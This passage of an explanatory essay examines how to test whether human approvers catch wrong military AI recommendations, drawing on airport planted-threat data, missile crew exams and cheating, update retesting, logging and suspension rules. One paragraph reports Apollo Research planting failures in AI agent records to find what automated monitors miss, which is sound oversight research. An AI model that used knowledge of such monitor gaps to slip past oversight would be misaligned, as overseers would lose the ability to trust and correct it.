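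If an officer handles 100 cases a shift and 2 of them are planted errors, 300 trials take 150 shifts. A command with several officers can pool their results and finish sooner. Monthly nuclear exercises with one planted error each would take 25 years to reach 300 trials, longer than any president serves, so no realistic programme can show that a president would stop 99 per cent of false warnings. The warning teams can assess many simulated alarms in a day, so a nuclear force can run enough trials to test their part of the chain statistically.

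### What airports have found

Airports run the largest seeded tests on public record. The screening system adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag, and screeners press a button if they suspect a threat. The system then shows whether it had added one. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed nearly 1.2 million of these planted images, seen by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*.

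The same airport also ran 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through its checkpoints. Screeners found the items in 79 per cent of the tests, a lower rate than for planted images. A screener who scored one standard deviation above average on planted images had about one and a half times the average screener's odds of passing a covert test. Planted-image scores are therefore useful for comparing screeners or periods, but a score of 90 per cent does not mean that a screener would find 90 per cent of real bombs.

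Some of the threat images planted in X-ray baggage screening look fake. For *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger had 51 screeners rate 600 of them. About a third contained a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65 per cent for threats added to loose items in a tray and 8 per cent for those added to bags. An error planted in an intelligence summary could be just as easy to spot because of unusual wording or an impossible time.

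Planted threats are also far more common than real ones, and made up 2.9 per cent of the images at the airport Buser studied. People are more likely to miss a target that seldom appears. Frequent tests may keep screeners alert, which is one purpose of the system, but the scores are then a poor guide to performance in a quiet month without tests.

Scores at that airport rose over the four years. The screeners may have improved, or they may have come to recognise the images, although the airport replaced at least a tenth of them every year. The data cannot separate the two explanations. They also contain no usable false-alarm rate, because screeners pressed the same button for oversized liquids as for bombs.

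Scoring individuals reliably takes more trials than a manager might expect. In the first half-year, each screener had to see 93 planted images before 70 per cent of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people. By the last half-year the number had risen to 189, because most screeners scored so highly that chance accounted for more of the differences between their scores. Reaching 90 per cent would have required 728 images per screener, more than anyone saw in the period.

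The X-ray machines in this study did not detect explosives automatically, so the screeners' task resembles a crew's search for threats when the software has given no alert. The study is weaker evidence about people who have to overrule a recommendation.

### Missile crews and air defenders

American missile crews practise constantly, but much of the practice tests whether they follow an order rather than how well they judge it. The Air Force usually holds simulated launches twice a year, and an officer quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Minot Simulates ICBM Launches* said their basic objective was to assess the weapon system's reliability. A crew could meet that objective without having to spot a false message. The crew simulator could be used for a harder test. An instructor told Breaking Defense (2014) that it lets staff "drop" a fault on a crew and watch it respond as it would on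 alert.

The crews' written tests show that people may cheat, or tolerate cheating, when their careers depend on the score. The pass mark in the monthly examination was 90 per cent, but officers seeking promotion pressed subordinates for perfect results, according to Exchange Monitor's *ICBM Force Leaders Removed From Command in Cheating Scandal*. In January 2014 the Air Force said it had implicated 92 officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, almost half of the base's missile crews. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *92 missileers implicated in cheating scandal* reports that investigators suspected about 40 of cheating and thought the rest had probably known and kept quiet.

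Earlier in the investigation, when it had implicated only 34 officers, the head of STRATCOM had ordered the entire missile force to retake the examination. *ICBM Force Retakes Nuclear Proficiency Exam*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that 95.6 per cent of the 472 officers who retook it passed, a rate that a spokeswoman said was in line with historical averages. The result suggests that most crews knew the material, and that the pass rate would never have revealed the cheating because it looked normal throughout. The Air Force now records only whether an officer passed or failed, which removes the reward for a perfect score.

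Staff can also learn the pattern of a test without cheating. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *U.S. ICBM Force*, a security team at an American missile base failed an exercise that its commander said had run "in a way that we've never seen before" and had confused his airmen. The team's results in familiar exercises had been a poor guide to how it would handle an unfamiliar attack.

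The best public evaluation of air-defence decisions, the US Navy's trial of a new display after the Vincennes disaster, used eight teams and 32 runs. Even if no team had fired on a harmless aircraft, 32 runs would have been too few to rule out a failure rate of about 9 per cent. The upper limit would actually have been higher, because runs by the same team are not independent.

### Is anyone testing the review of military AI?

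No armed force appears to have published a test in 2025 or 2026 that counts how many wrong AI recommendations its officers stop, though secret tests may exist. Published research on military users has mostly measured other things. *AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces the abstract of a study that used strike scenarios to measure trust in military AI. The study found that trust varied with the perceived stakes and the information on the screen. Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) reports that training made cadets more appropriately sceptical. That is encouraging, but it does not show that trained officers would catch a mislabelled track with three minutes left.

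Civilian research has a similar gap. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), work on human oversight is mostly theory and controlled studies with artificial tasks. Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, report that Apollo has planted failures in the records of AI agents at two leading companies to see what the automated monitors miss. They know of no comparable public test of the people who review what those monitors flag, and they recommend one. They cite the example of American clinical laboratories, which must analyse samples without being told the results, which the regulator already knows.

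The Pentagon may not be collecting the data needed to test whether human approval catches errors. In October 2026 GAO, Congress's auditor, published a survey of officials on ten of the department's AI projects. Officials on three of the projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system once it was in use, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

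### Retesting after an update

A test result applies to one crew using one version of the software. An update can make the software more accurate and still lead reviewers to miss more errors. Suppose the old version is wrong in 50 of 1,000 recommendations and reviewers stop 90 per cent of the errors, so that 5 get past. The new version is wrong in only 25, but the reviewers have come to trust it and stop only 70 per cent, so 7 or 8 get past. If only the software were tested, the update would look like an improvement.

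The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy requires the department to adopt the most advanced models within 30 days of their release. War on the Rocks' *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* argues that such models change too often to be tested once and then deployed indefinitely. Completing 300 trials in 30 days means planting ten errors a day. If planted errors make up 2 per cent of cases, the command must handle 500 cases a day, which is realistic for a large targeting staff in wartime but not for one ship.

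A smaller command could keep the old version in service while it runs 60 trials on the new one. If the human approvers catch every error in those trials, the failure rate is probably no higher than about 5 per cent. The command could then use the new version more widely as more results come in, but 60 trials would not justify letting the software recommend firing on aircraft that might be airliners.

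Systems can also fall below standard without an update. In *TSA Should Ensure Screening Technologies Continue to Meet Detection Requirements after Deployment* (2019), GAO asked the US airport security agency to keep checking its machines in service. Some explosives detectors had stopped meeting the requirements for detection, false alarms or both, according to Security Magazine.

### Logs for the investigator

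Fogarty could check his witnesses' memories against the Aegis tapes. An investigator of an AI-assisted decision needs more than the sensor data:

- every report and sensor reading that the software received, with its age and source
- the software's version and settings, and the instructions given to any language model
- the recommendation and confidence score exactly as the approver's screen displayed them
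- what the approver opened, whom they asked, and what answer came back
- the approver's first view, final decision and reason, with the time left at each point
- who set the deadline, the firing mode and the default

The system has to save the original output, because a language model may answer the same question differently the next day. The clocks on different systems also need to agree to within a second or so, because important events can be seconds apart. According to Iran, the operator fired his first missile at flight 752 about 20 seconds after his message about it failed.

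A command should audit complete records before an accident happens. GAO reported in 2016 that some American airports had not sent their planted-image test results to the national database in any year it examined, partly because their software was incompatible. Screeners had taken the tests, but the Transportation Security Administration could make only limited use of the results to improve training.

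### When to suspend use

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| A planted item reaches a live system, or nobody can account for it | Stop testing and warn every command that may have received it |
| Too many wrong recommendations get past | Suspend that type of recommendation until the crew passes a new test |
| The crew refuses too many real threats or answers too late | Change the deadline, the staffing or the default |
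| Officers decide faster than anyone could read the evidence | Cut the number of cases per officer |
| The crew cannot find threats without the software | Stop counting the crew as an independent check, and restore manual practice |
| The log does not show what the approver saw | Suspend use except in self-defence until the recording works |

The trigger for the second row should allow for chance. Suppose a command plants 60 errors every three months and accepts that a crew will miss 5 per cent of them, or about three. If it suspends use at seven misses, a crew that misses 5 per cent on average would reach the trigger in about 3 per cent of those periods, while a crew that misses 20 per cent would reach it in 97 per cent.

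Under European rules, many airports require screeners with low scores to retrain and pass a test before returning to the X-ray screen. This is fair when the problem is one person's skill. But if most officers miss the same planted error, the command should first examine the display, the deadline and the briefing.

Suspending the software is also dangerous, because real attacks continue while it is off. If a crew stops 80 of 100 incoming missiles with flawed software and 50 without it, switching the software off lets 30 more missiles through. The command therefore has to test the fallback before relying on it. It is sometimes safer to keep the software running within narrower limits while engineers repair it.
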